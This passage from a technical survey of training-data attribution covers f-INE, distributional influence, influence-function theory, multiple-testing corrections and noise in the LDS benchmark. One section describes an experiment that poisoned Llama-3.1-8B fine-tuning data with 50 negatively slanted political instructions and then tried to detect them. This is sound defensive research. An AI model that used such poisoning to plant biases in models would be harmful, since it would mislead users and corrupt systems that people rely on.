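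Panda and colleagues borrow their definition of influence from privacy auditing, where an attacker tries to tell from a trained model whether a particular person's data was used to train it. Suppose someone trains a model either with or without a certain example and shows us only the measured output. The example is more influential the more easily we can guess whether it was included.

Let $P$ be the distribution of outputs over runs with the example and $Q$ the distribution over runs without it. A guessing rule can go wrong in two ways. Its false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is how often it guesses "without" for a model trained with the example, and its miss rate $\beta$ is how often it guesses "with" for a model trained without it. The trade-off curve gives the lowest miss rate that any rule can achieve at each false-alarm rate:

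$$T(P,Q)(\alpha) = \min\{\beta : \text{false-alarm rate} \le \alpha\}$$

These curves can cross, and then neither example is more influential overall. Suppose accuracy also has bell-shaped training noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the value Jordan measured on CIFAR-10. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, we would detect the removal of the steady example in 5% of runs and the removal of the occasional example in 11%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the order reverses, with 27% for the steady example and 19% for the occasional one.

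If $P$ and $Q$ are bell curves with the same spread, a single number describes the whole trade-off curve:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.975)$ is about 1.96. The formula gives the same $\mu$ at every threshold. This $\mu$ is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation between runs, and its sign gives the direction of the effect. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, we would detect a removal with $\mu = 1$ about 26% of the time and one with $\mu = 3$ about 91% of the time.

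Adding runs tends to shrink the p-value of a real effect but does not systematically change $\mu$. The standard error equals the effect at $2/\mu^2$ runs per arm, so the earlier estimate of 86,000 runs for a typical CIFAR-10 image corresponds to a $\mu$ of only about 0.005.

Panda and colleagues argue that this one number is enough for neural networks because training consists of many small, similar updates. They adapt a theorem from privacy research that resembles the central limit theorem. As the number of updates grows, the trade-off curve for the whole sequence approaches the curve for two bell curves of equal width. If update $i$ has influence $\mu_i$, the sequence has influence at most $\sqrt{\sum_i\mu_i^2}$.

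This argument does not imply that a final output has a bell-shaped distribution. The limit describes what someone could infer from the results of every update, but the final accuracy contains much less information. The occasional example is a counterexample, since removing it splits the runs into two groups. If $\mu$ were always sufficient, the problem that motivates the method could not arise in neural networks.

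### Computing a score from one run

Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of runs with and without each example. The f-INE algorithm instead collects values over the course of a single run:

1. Train the model on the full dataset, and train a second model from different starting weights alongside it.
2. After each epoch, draw a random batch, add the example to it, and average the gradient dot products between the batch and the query.
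3. Draw another random batch without the example and do the same.
4. Compute the average from step 2 on the second model, and subtract it from both values. This is meant to remove trends that all runs share.
5. Treat the values with the example as draws from $P$ and those without it as draws from $Q$. Try every threshold between the smallest and largest values, compute $\mu$ at each, and keep the one with the largest magnitude.

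(The method therefore needs two models, although Panda and colleagues describe it as using a single run.)

Their largest test used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They added 50 instructions with negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden to a clean fine-tuning dataset, and did the same for abortion. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made negative answers to ten test questions per topic more common. They saved 100 checkpoints in each of three runs and compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages gradient similarities over checkpoints.

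For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the poisoned instructions on average, compared with 44% for LESS. That is roughly 30 of the 50 instructions for f-INE and 22 for LESS, while a random ranking would find 10. f-INE also found more of the poisoned instructions than LESS for abortion. Its scores varied less between runs, with an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute mean) 64% lower than that of LESS.

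On simpler tasks, f-INE had little or no advantage over methods that add or average scores. It found wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 about as well as TracIn, and better than TRAK and influence functions.

### Can one run's epochs replace independent runs?

Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the values from one run are not independent. They use gradient products, which approximate changes in loss, because the loss itself falls steadily during training. But gradient products can also change systematically as the model learns, in which case their spread across epochs reflects both that change and random variation.

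Even if the values from one run's checkpoints were independent, they would still need to have the same distribution as values from separate runs. Someone training one model has a 90% chance of getting a run in which removing the occasional example would make no difference, and more checkpoints from that run cannot show that removing it would matter in the other 10% of runs.

The algorithm also never trains a model without the example. It leaves the example out of a batch, but evaluates both batches using weights trained on the full dataset. The score therefore measures whether the example's gradient stands out from other examples' gradients during this run. Like TracIn, it does not follow the effect of a removal through later updates.

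One subtly slanted instruction about Biden's childhood got a $\mu$ of 2.64. If that score described retraining, we could recognise a model trained without this instruction 84% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 5%. That seems unlikely when 49 similar instructions remain, and Panda and colleagues did not retrain without it to check. The score is better used to rank training examples than to measure how detectable a removal would be.

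### How the threshold search inflates scores

Choosing the largest $\mu$ over all thresholds makes even an example with no influence look influential. Suppose each list has 100 independent values from the same normal distribution, so the true $\mu$ is zero. At a threshold fixed near the median, the estimate has an average magnitude of about 0.14. Searching all thresholds between the 5th and 95th percentiles raises the average magnitude of the largest estimate above 0.3. A more extreme threshold can make the estimate infinite if it lies above every value in one list but not in the other. The published algorithm has no rule for this case, so a working program must skip or cap such thresholds.

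The second model may cause a larger error because step 4 subtracts its value for the batch that contains the example. In the list with the example, both models use that batch, so some of the chance variation from drawing it cancels. This does not happen in the list without the example, where the models use different batches, so that list will tend to be more spread out even if the example has no effect. If its standard deviation is twice as large and the means are equal, a threshold at two standard deviations of the narrower list gives $\mu = 1$.

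Panda and colleagues credit f-INE's success on the Biden instruction to a long right tail in the values without the instruction. An unequal spread could produce the same pattern. Redrawing the batches at the same checkpoints and using a separate batch for the second model could test this.

Inflated scores also lower the coefficient of variation, which makes the scores look more stable. If an example's scores have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the coefficient is 1. Adding 0.3 to every score reduces it to 0.12 without changing any ranking. Part of the 64% reduction could come from this, so rank correlations or top-$k$ overlaps between runs would be a fairer comparison. The share of poisoned instructions found is better evidence because it depends only on the ranking.

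### Mean, variance and Wasserstein influence

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compare the outputs of runs with and without an example, but they measure the difference in the units of the output. Let $X$ be the output of a run with the example and $Y$ the output of a run without it. They consider three measures:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y]-\mathbb{E}[X], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X), \qquad W_2(X,Y)$$

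The difference in means is the expected influence defined earlier, but with the subtraction in the opposite order. The difference in variances shows whether removing the example makes training less predictable. $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability mass of one distribution must move to match the other. With equal numbers of runs, it is the root mean square of the gaps between the two lists of outputs when both are sorted and paired in order.

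The table shows these measures for the steady and occasional examples, assuming accuracy doesn't otherwise vary, and for example A from the toy model of two updates.

| Example removed | Change in mean | Change in variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady example | +0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Occasional example | +0.1 | +0.09 | 0.32 |
| A in the toy model | 0 | −0.0625 | 0.25 |

To predict the distribution without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full dataset. They use unrolled differentiation or an influence function to estimate how each model's output would change if training examples were removed, then compare the original outputs with the shifted ones. They tested this with 50 networks on the UCI Concrete data, removing a random 10% of the examples. The predicted outputs were closer than the original outputs to those of retrained networks,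 both in mean and in Wasserstein distance.

In a one-dimensional regression task, the most influential training example depended on the measure used. Removing one point shifted the mean prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the mean only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, and the neighbour had the largest Wasserstein influence. On MNIST, influence functions identified training images whose removal was predicted to reduce the variance of an output with little change in its mean, and retraining confirmed this.

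Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked 20 random removals of 10% of the data by their measured effects, using 50 runs for each removal. The table shows the percentage of the top two removals by size of mean change that were also in the top two by another measure, averaged over queries. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10% on average.

| Data | Mean and Wasserstein | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
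| UCI Concrete | 47% | 8% |
| MNIST | 54% | 11% |

The mean and variance rankings thus agreed on the top removals no more than expected by chance. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since a variance estimated from 50 runs has a typical error of about 20%. Repeating each ranking with new runs would show how much of the disagreement is noise. In the same experiments, only unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance well. Influence functions did not, despite their success in the MNIST demonstration.

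Wasserstein distances need particular care because they are never negative, so sampling noise can make them positive even when there is no real effect. The $W_2$ distance between two samples is always at least as large as the difference between their means. With 50 independent runs per arm and no real effect, the root-mean-square value of $W_2$ is therefore at least 0.2 standard deviations of the training noise. A useful baseline is the distance between two separate sets of full-data runs.

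*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores groups of examples by a related measure, how much removing the group increases uncertainty about a query. This uncertainty comes from a statistical approximation to the network, so it is not the same as the variation between training runs.

### The larger experiments

The published version of the distributional work adds two experiments. In the main one, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and used EK-FAC influence functions to choose 5,000 training images to remove. They compared choosing a separate set for each model from that model's own scores with choosing one shared set from the scores averaged over all ten models. They then retrained each model with its original seed. Both approaches improved average test accuracy over training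 on all the data, and the shared set improved it more.

They argue that if influence functions predicted each run perfectly, a set chosen for one model should work at least as well for that model as a shared set. The result therefore suggests that influence functions predict average behaviour better than that of a particular run. But averaging ten scores also reduces the method's random errors, which could explain the result. Reusing a seed after removing 5,000 images also does not recreate the original batches, so the experiment did not really test predictions for a fixed run. Retraining with new seeds would have been a more direct test for choosing future data.

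This experiment used only mean influence, so it is evidence for averaging scores but not for comparing whole distributions. The other experiment compared distributions, using five image-generating diffusion models trained on artworks. Mean influence, Wasserstein influence and scores from a single model each selected different training images. Mlodozeniec and colleagues did not retrain the diffusion models to check which selection was right.

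### Why influence functions appear as a limit

Two theorems explain how influence functions could predict a distribution of models even when the loss has many low points. The first follows a training run while reducing the weight of example $z$. Let $L$ be the average training loss, and replace it with $L - \epsilon\,\ell_z$, where $\ell_z$ is the loss on $z$. Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ removes the example. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the weights with respect to $\epsilon$ after $t$ updates. Averaged over the choice of batch, each update changes it as follows:

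$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \eta_t\big[\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t) - H(\theta_t)\,r_t\big]$$

The gradient term adds the direct effect of giving $z$ less weight at this update. The Hessian term pulls the weights back, most strongly where the loss curves sharply. The derivative stops changing when the two balance:

$$H r = \nabla\ell_z, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$$

Multiplying this by $1/n$ and the query's gradient gives exactly the influence function.

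In one dimension, with a gradient of 1, a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit of $r_t$ is 0.5. Starting from 0, $r_t$ reaches 0.45 after 10 updates and 0.49 after 20. If the curvature is 0.02, the limit is 50, but $r_t$ reaches only about 2 after 20 updates. In nearly flat directions, an influence function therefore describes a state that a real run may never reach.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove convergence for plain stochastic gradient descent under these assumptions:

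- The gradient of $\ell_z$ and the Hessian are bounded and change smoothly, and the weights and their derivatives stay bounded.
- The learning rates shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The run converges to a local minimum, and convergence near minima is fast enough.
- At the minima, every curvature that is not zero stays above some fixed positive value.
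- The gradient of $\ell_z$ has no component in directions where the loss is completely flat. Otherwise $r_t$ would keep growing.

Different runs can end at different minima of the loss. Each run then has its own influence function, so applying the formula to each model in a set approximates a set of models trained without $z$. In directions where the loss is completely flat, the derivative can keep a part that depends on the run's history, and the influence function leaves this part out. It hardly affected the predictions for a small network on the Concrete data.

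The second theorem describes training as drawing final weights from a Boltzmann distribution, which favours weights with a low loss:

$$p_\epsilon(\theta) \propto e^{-\beta(L(\theta)-\epsilon\,\ell_z(\theta))}$$

(Here $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly training favours low loss, not the miss rate.) A noisy version of gradient descent converges to this distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ask which small shift $\epsilon\,r(\theta)$, added to the weights of every full-data model, brings their distribution closest to the one without $z$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. As $\beta$ grows, the distribution concentrates on the lowest points of the loss, and the leading term that depends on the shift is

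$$\epsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,r^\top H r - r^\top\nabla\ell_z\Big]$$

after dividing by $\beta$. This is smallest when $Hr = \nabla\ell_z$, the same equation as before. When $\epsilon$ is small enough, no other smooth shift does better.

This theorem assumes conditions on smoothness and curvature, and also that $\ell_z$ has the same value at every global minimum of the loss. That holds, for example, if every global minimum fits $z$ perfectly. If $\ell_z$ differs between minima, removing $z$ can change which solutions training tends to reach.

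An influence function estimates a small shift in each model near its own minimum, so it cannot capture a run moving to a different minimum. If removing certain examples helps by sending a tenth of runs to a better solution, the influence functions of the full-data models will miss that effect. Neither theorem shows how large the error is for a finite training run or a real removal, so influence functions still need to be checked against retraining.

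### False positives when testing thousands of examples

Testing many examples will turn up some large effects by chance, whichever measure is used. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that when no effect is real, the expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the significance threshold. Testing all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images against one query at the 5% level would then give about 2,500. If 500 images had real effects and the test detected 80% of them, about 86% of the positive results would still be false.

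This also happens on a small scale. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which studies attribution to a model's internal features, reports more than 30 tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Two were significant at the 5% level, about as many as one would expect by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, which suits a claim that a particular document caused a harmful behaviour. For 50,000 tests, the threshold becomes one in a million, and an estimated effect has to be about 4.9 standard errors from zero instead of 2. Reaching that threshold with an effect of the same size takes about six times as many runs.

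The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the selected examples, which is often enough for choosing data to inspect. One sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and selects it and every smaller one. Here $q$ is the accepted share, such as 5%. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.016, 0.019 and 0.045, and five above 0.1. The limits for the first five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure selects the first four, even though the third exceeds its own limit. Bonferroni would select only the first, and an uncorrected test would select five.

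*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, compared Bonferroni with the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in tests with planted effects. Benjamini–Hochberg detected more of the effects, but a much smaller share of its detections were correct.

Neither correction fixes invalid p-values, such as those from the t-test in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, which counts the same runs many times. Attribution tests are also rarely independent, because thousands of comparisons may share the same full-data models, and an unusual set of those models would shift all the comparisons together. Dividing $q$ by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$, which is about 11.4 for 50,000 tests, makes Benjamini–Hochberg valid under any kind of dependence.

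A permutation test avoids assuming bell-shaped noise. If the runs are independent, one shuffles the labels "with" and "without" among them $K$ times and recomputes the effect $T$ after each shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which compares the internal representations of different models, gives the p-value as

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles with } T \ge T_{\text{observed}}\}}{K+1}$$

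Adding one to the count keeps the p-value from being zero, but the test cannot give strong evidence from a few runs. With ten runs per arm, there are only 184,756 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot meaningfully fall below about five in a million, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of one in a million.

Retraining on random subsets allows another check, using dummy examples. For each training example, one adds a dummy to the regression and decides by a separate coin flip whether each subset "contains" it. The dummies play no part in training, so any influence they appear to have is noise. If the 100 highest estimates include 10 dummies, probably about 10 of the 90 real examples are there by chance too. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) counted the dummies among its top 100 estimates to see how quickly the estimates improved with more models. Lin and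 colleagues use a more formal version, called knockoffs, to limit false positives when searching for poisoned data.

When full retraining is too slow to test every example, one can use gradient scores to choose a short list, then retrain without each example on it. With 50 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.001, and meeting it takes about 2.8 times as many runs per example as an uncorrected test, rather than six times as many. The retraining runs must be new, because an example chosen for its large effect in one set of runs will usually show a smaller effect in the next.

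## Checking attribution methods against noisy retraining

The LDS also relies on retraining models on random subsets of the training data. Training noise in the retrained models' outputs keeps even a perfect method's score below 1. Vary and colleagues show how much this noise lowers the score and how to correct for it with only two runs per subset.

### How noise lowers a perfect score

An attribution method's predictions are noisy too, so Vary and colleagues split them in the same way as the retrained models' outputs:

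$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi), \qquad g(S,\zeta) = G(S) + \gamma(S,\zeta)$$

As before, $F$ is the average output over runs on subset $S$, and $\varepsilon$ is the training noise. $G$ is the average of the prediction $g$ over all the randomness in computing the scores, and $\gamma$ is the attribution noise. Evaluators usually train $R$ models on each subset and average their outputs to get $\bar f_R$.

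Suppose we keep one set of scores and ask how training noise changes the Pearson correlation between predictions and outputs. If the retrained models are independent of the models behind the scores, the noise leaves the covariance unchanged but adds to the variance of the outputs:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g,\bar f_R) = \mathrm{Cov}(g,F), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar f_R) = \sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}$$

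Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\rho_R = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,F)}{\sigma_g\sqrt{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with the noise-free average $F$, and $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$ is the noise-to-signal ratio. More subsets give a more precise estimate of $\rho_R$ but do not bring it any closer to $\rho$. Statisticians call this effect attenuation, and Charles Spearman described it in 1904. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings, and *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) uses the same formula to calculate the highest correlation that any model could reach with them.

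Vary and colleagues measured $\lambda$ using 8,000 to 12,000 retrained models per task, each trained on a random half of the data. The last three columns show the factor $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, which is also the correlation a perfect method would get.

| Task | Subsets × runs | Queries | Median $\lambda$ | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300 × 40 | 2,000 | 3.43 | 0.475 | 0.770 | 0.924 |
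| Question–sentence pairs (QNLI), BERT | 400 × 20 | 2,000 | 0.19 | 0.917 | 0.982 | 0.995 |
| Wikipedia text (WikiText-2), GPT-2 | 400 × 20 | 481 | 0.39 | 0.848 | 0.963 | 0.990 |

The two language models are much less noisy, probably in part because every run starts from the same pretrained weights.

Attenuation can therefore distort comparisons between tasks. With five runs per subset, Park and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.413 for TRAK with 100 models on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on the BERT task. Vary and colleagues copied both training set-ups, so their factors should roughly apply. Dividing by them gives about 0.54 and 0.60, which means that noise accounts for almost two-thirds of the gap. (This is approximate, because it applies the factor for a median query to an average over queries.)

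LDS values from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. Deng and colleagues train one model per subset in their *dattri* benchmark, *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) uses three, and Park and colleagues use five. Bae and colleagues use 20 on CIFAR-10 and 100 on small regression tasks, because they noticed the LDS rose as they added runs. On a task as noisy as CIFAR-10, attribution scores with a noise-free correlation of 0.50 would have an LDS of about 0.24 with one run per subset, 0.34 with three, 0.39 with five and 0.46 with 20.

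The score a perfect method can get also depends on the share of the data that the evaluator removes. If the effects of training examples add up, $\sigma_F^2$ is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the data in each subset. Removing 5% of CIFAR-10 instead of half would then raise $\lambda$ from 3.43 to about 18, and a perfect method would get only 0.47 with five runs per subset. Bae and colleagues found that the LDS dropped sharply in the extreme case of leave-one-out retraining. In the *dattri* benchmark, none of nine methods predicted leave-one-out results for neural networks better than chance, although six did better than chance on the LDS.

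Retraining on every subset with the same randomness avoids attenuation when the target is single-run influence. Lee and colleagues do this by restarting each retraining from a saved optimiser state and keeping the data in the same order.

### Correcting the score

Two runs on the same subset differ only because of training noise, so their differences show how much noise to subtract. The correction for one query works as follows:

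1. Train $R \ge 2$ models with independent seeds on each of $m$ subsets.
2. For each subset, compute the mean output and the variance between runs.
3. Average these variances over subsets to estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
4. Compute the variance of the mean outputs across subsets, and subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The remainder estimates $\sigma_F^2$.
5. Divide the covariance between predictions and mean outputs by $\sigma_g\sigma_F$.

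Here is a hypothetical case with four subsets and two runs on each.

| Subset | Prediction | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean output | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The mean outputs have a variance of 4.67, the predictions have a variance of 1.67, and their covariance is 2.33. The ordinary correlation is therefore $2.33/\sqrt{1.67\times4.67} = 0.84$. The estimated noise variance of a single run is 2, so averaging two runs leaves a noise variance of 1. Subtracting this from 4.67 gives 3.67, and the corrected correlation is $2.33/\sqrt{1.67\times3.67} = 0.94$.

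*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the same subtraction for repeated brain recordings. The subtraction can overshoot when data are limited, and the fMRI study found some corrected correlations above 1. Vary and colleagues cap such values at 1 and return 0 if the estimated signal variance is not positive.

The LDS uses Spearman's correlation, so they then convert the result with a formula that holds when predictions and outputs jointly follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution:

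$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}$$

Under the Gaussian assumption, a Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to an LDS of 0.48. Across 220 combinations of task, method, ensemble size and number of runs, the average LDS stayed within 0.006 of the value predicted by this assumption. However, the BERT and GPT-2 data were not exactly Gaussian even after averaging over runs. On GPT-2 the deviation grew with more averaging, so it doesn't come from training noise alone. I expect larger errors for a query whose outputs fall into separate clusters. For such a query, the corrected Pearson correlation is safer to report because it doesn't need the Gaussian assumption.

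### More subsets or more runs per subset?

With a budget of $N$ training runs, more runs per subset means fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues prove that the typical error of plain averaging is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{R}{N}} + \frac{\lambda}{R}$$

The first term comes from having only $N/R$ subsets and the second from attenuation. Even with the best choice of $R$, this bound shrinks only as $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. With the correction, $R$ can stay fixed and the bound shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many.

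In the proof, the bound for the corrected score is proportional to $(1+\lambda/R)\sqrt{R/N}$, which is smallest when $R$ is close to $\lambda$. At CIFAR-10's median $\lambda$, using two to five runs per subset keeps the bound within 4% of its minimum. Two runs per subset work best for the less noisy language tasks.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the correction with two runs per subset left much less bias than plain averaging did with 20. The reference score came from separate runs, but Vary and colleagues had corrected it in the same way, so the test could miss an error that affects both scores.

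Their other test, which avoids this problem, checks an estimate of the ordinary five-run LDS, attenuation included, which one may want when comparing a new result with published ones. The estimate uses two runs per subset and multiplies the corrected correlation by $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/5}$. Compared with ordinary five-run scores from separate runs, it reached a typical error of about 0.01 with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings than plain averaging. Using two runs instead of five on the same number of subsets would by itself give a factor of 2.5.

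Two details of the experiments limit these results. To keep the correction stable, Vary and colleagues never let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance. With two runs per subset, this floor leaves some attenuation in any query with $\lambda$ above 6, and some CIFAR-10 queries probably exceed that. In the GPT-2 experiment, they reused each seed for all 400 subsets. A seed that raises the output equally on every subset does not change the correlation, so they subtracted each seed's average before estimating the noise. But shared seeds can still make the results for different subsets depend on one another, and the proofs assume independent subsets.

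### Correcting for a small number of subsets

Spearman's correlation has a bias of its own when there are few subsets. The size of the bias depends on Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. With $m$ subsets, the average Spearman correlation is

$$\frac{(m-2)\rho + 3\tau}{m+1}$$

For Gaussian data with a true Spearman correlation of 0.40, $\tau$ is about 0.27. The average score would be 0.36 with nine subsets and 0.396 with 100. Solving for $\rho$ gives an unbiased estimate:

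$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(m+1)\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{m-2}$$

On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it, and four subsets were enough for a typical error of 3.2% of the LDS. However, the test averaged each subset's output over 40 runs, so four subsets took 160 runs. It also measured the error against the score from all 300 subsets in the same bank.

The correction works well because the LDS is an average over 2,000 queries, which reduces random error but not the bias. For a single query with 32 subsets, the random error is about 0.18, so removing a bias of about 0.01 makes no practical difference.

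### Forecasting the score of a larger ensemble

Noise in the attribution scores lowers the LDS in the same way, and averaging over models reduces it. Let $c$ be the variance of the attribution noise across subsets divided by the variance of $G$. If an ensemble of $K$ models has a correlation of $\rho_K$, the forecast for $E$ models is

$$\rho_E \approx \rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}$$

Estimating $c$ requires no further retraining if there are at least two models per subset. The noise variance is estimated by taking the difference between two models' predictions for each subset and halving the variance of these differences across subsets. Subtracting $1/K$ of this estimate from the variance of the averaged predictions gives the variance of $G$.

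The forecast can change which method looks better. Suppose method A has $c = 4$ and method B has $c = 0.5$.

| Method | 2 models (measured) | 10 models (forecast) | Unlimited models (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Method B is better for someone who can afford only two models, and method A for someone who can afford ten.

In Vary and colleagues' tests, forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and the BERT task, and within 0.005 on GPT-2. TRAK scores from single CIFAR-10 models were so noisy that the forecast needed five models. The formula describes an average ensemble, so a particular set of models can do better or worse. Adding subsets does not remove that uncertainty.

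### Why a stable LDS can go with unstable scores

In *dattri*, Deng and colleagues tested how much the LDS varies, using a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-9 on two-class CIFAR. They first scored models from five different seeds against the same subsets. They then kept the scored model's seed fixed and used five independent sets of subsets. The error bars were small in both tests, except for methods with an LDS close to zero.

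These error bars are standard errors of a mean of five results, so the standard deviation of individual results is about 2.2 times as large. The bars also cannot be used to detect attenuation, because every set of subsets had one run per subset, so all had the same downward bias.

The LDS changes little between seeds even though individual scores change a lot. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples whose effects add up, and each score equals the true effect plus independent noise with four times the variance. Scores from two models then have a correlation of only 0.2, and the score of an example with a typical effect has the wrong sign 31% of the time. Yet each model's predictions for random halves of the training set have a correlation of about 0.45 with the noise-free outputs. This correlation varies by less than 0.01 between models because the 50,000 errors, though different for each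 model, have almost the same overall size.

Averaging over queries makes the LDS even more stable. With 100 subsets, the 95% interval for a single query is roughly ±0.2, whereas Park and colleagues report ±0.004 for the average over 2,000 CIFAR-10 queries. A stable LDS means only that a method is about equally accurate from one model to the next.

### Comparing two methods on a fixed budget

Training noise interferes less with ranking two methods than with measuring either one, because it multiplies both methods' correlations on a query by the same factor. The order of their average correlations can still change if one method does better mainly on noisy queries. Noise also shrinks the difference between the two methods' correlations. With $N$ runs in total and $R$ runs per subset, the difference divided by its standard error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{N/(R+\lambda)}$, so one run per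 subset is the most efficient choice for ranking. On CIFAR-10, reaching the same precision takes about 23% more runs in total with two runs per subset, and about 90% more with five.

With a budget of 500 runs, a comparison could go as follows:

1. Choose the target. For expected influence, give every retrained model its own seeds. For single-run influence, replay the same randomness on every subset and skip the noise correction.
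2. If only the ranking matters, train one model on each of 500 subsets. To report the noise-free LDS as well, train two on each of 250.
3. Save every model's output on every query. As quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, a toolkit's documentation page, points out, these outputs do not depend on the attribution method, so both methods can share them.
4. Compute both methods' scores with the same total compute, using models outside the evaluation bank. *dattri*, for example, provides 100 models per task and keeps 50 of them for evaluation. Tune each method's settings on separate models too.
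5. For each query, subtract one method's LDS from the other's, then average the differences. Resample the subsets with replacement about 1,000 times, using the same resample for both methods, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Separate intervals, such as the 0.387 ± 0.039 for SOURCE and 0.257 ± 0.015 for EK-FAC that Quirke and colleagues report, do not take into account that both methods faced the same subsets.
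6. Repeat the comparison with scores from a new set of models. Resampling the subsets leaves the scores unchanged, so it cannot show whether the winner depends on which models supplied the gradients.
7. Report the ordinary LDS, the corrected LDS if there were two runs per subset, the number and size of the subsets, the runs per subset and the ensemble size. If the methods' attribution noise differs a lot, add a forecast for the ensemble size that people would actually use.

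## Scoring groups of examples when individual scores do not repeat

An attribution method can have a high, stable LDS while its scores for single examples change from one run to the next. It may then be more useful to score groups of examples, such as everything from one website, in one format or on one topic.

Suppose each score is the example's expected influence plus noise that differs between runs. Let the expected influences have variance $V_g$ between groups and $V_w$ within them, and let the noise have variance $v$. If the noise is independent from example to example, the average scores of groups of $m$ examples have a correlation between two runs of

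$$\frac{V_g + V_w/m}{V_g + V_w/m + v/m}$$

With $V_g = 0.01$, $V_w = 0.99$ and $v = 9$, the correlation is 0.1 for single examples and 0.55 for groups of 1,000, even though group membership explains only 1% of the variation in influence. The correlation is higher for groups because the noise partly cancels within a group, leaving the influence that the members share.

Grouping examples at random does not raise the correlation, which stays at 0.1 however large the groups are. The members of a random group share no influence, so $V_g = 0$, and their true effects cancel as fast as the noise does.

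Shared errors can also undo the gain. If just 1% of the noise variance is common to all members of a group, the correlation for groups of 1,000 falls from 0.55 back to 0.1. Such errors could easily occur in practice. For example, if the model learns arithmetic early in one run, all the arithmetic examples may look less useful in that run than in another. Only more runs can reduce this kind of error.

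*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) compares random groups with clusters of examples that have similar raw features, internal representations or gradients. The last two kinds of cluster depend on a trained model, so a new run may produce different groups, while groups based on source or format stay the same. It helps to compare averages as well as sums, because a group can have a large sum in every run simply by containing many examples.

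### When the scores do not add up

Even without noise, individual scores can add up to the wrong total for a group. In the earlier example of three identical images, each has a leave-one-out effect of 0, but removing all three lowers performance from 1 to 0.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested sums of influence scores on logistic regression, which has a single best solution, so training noise does not affect the results. On each of five datasets, they removed 1,700 groups, which held between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The sums ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the effect of removing them.

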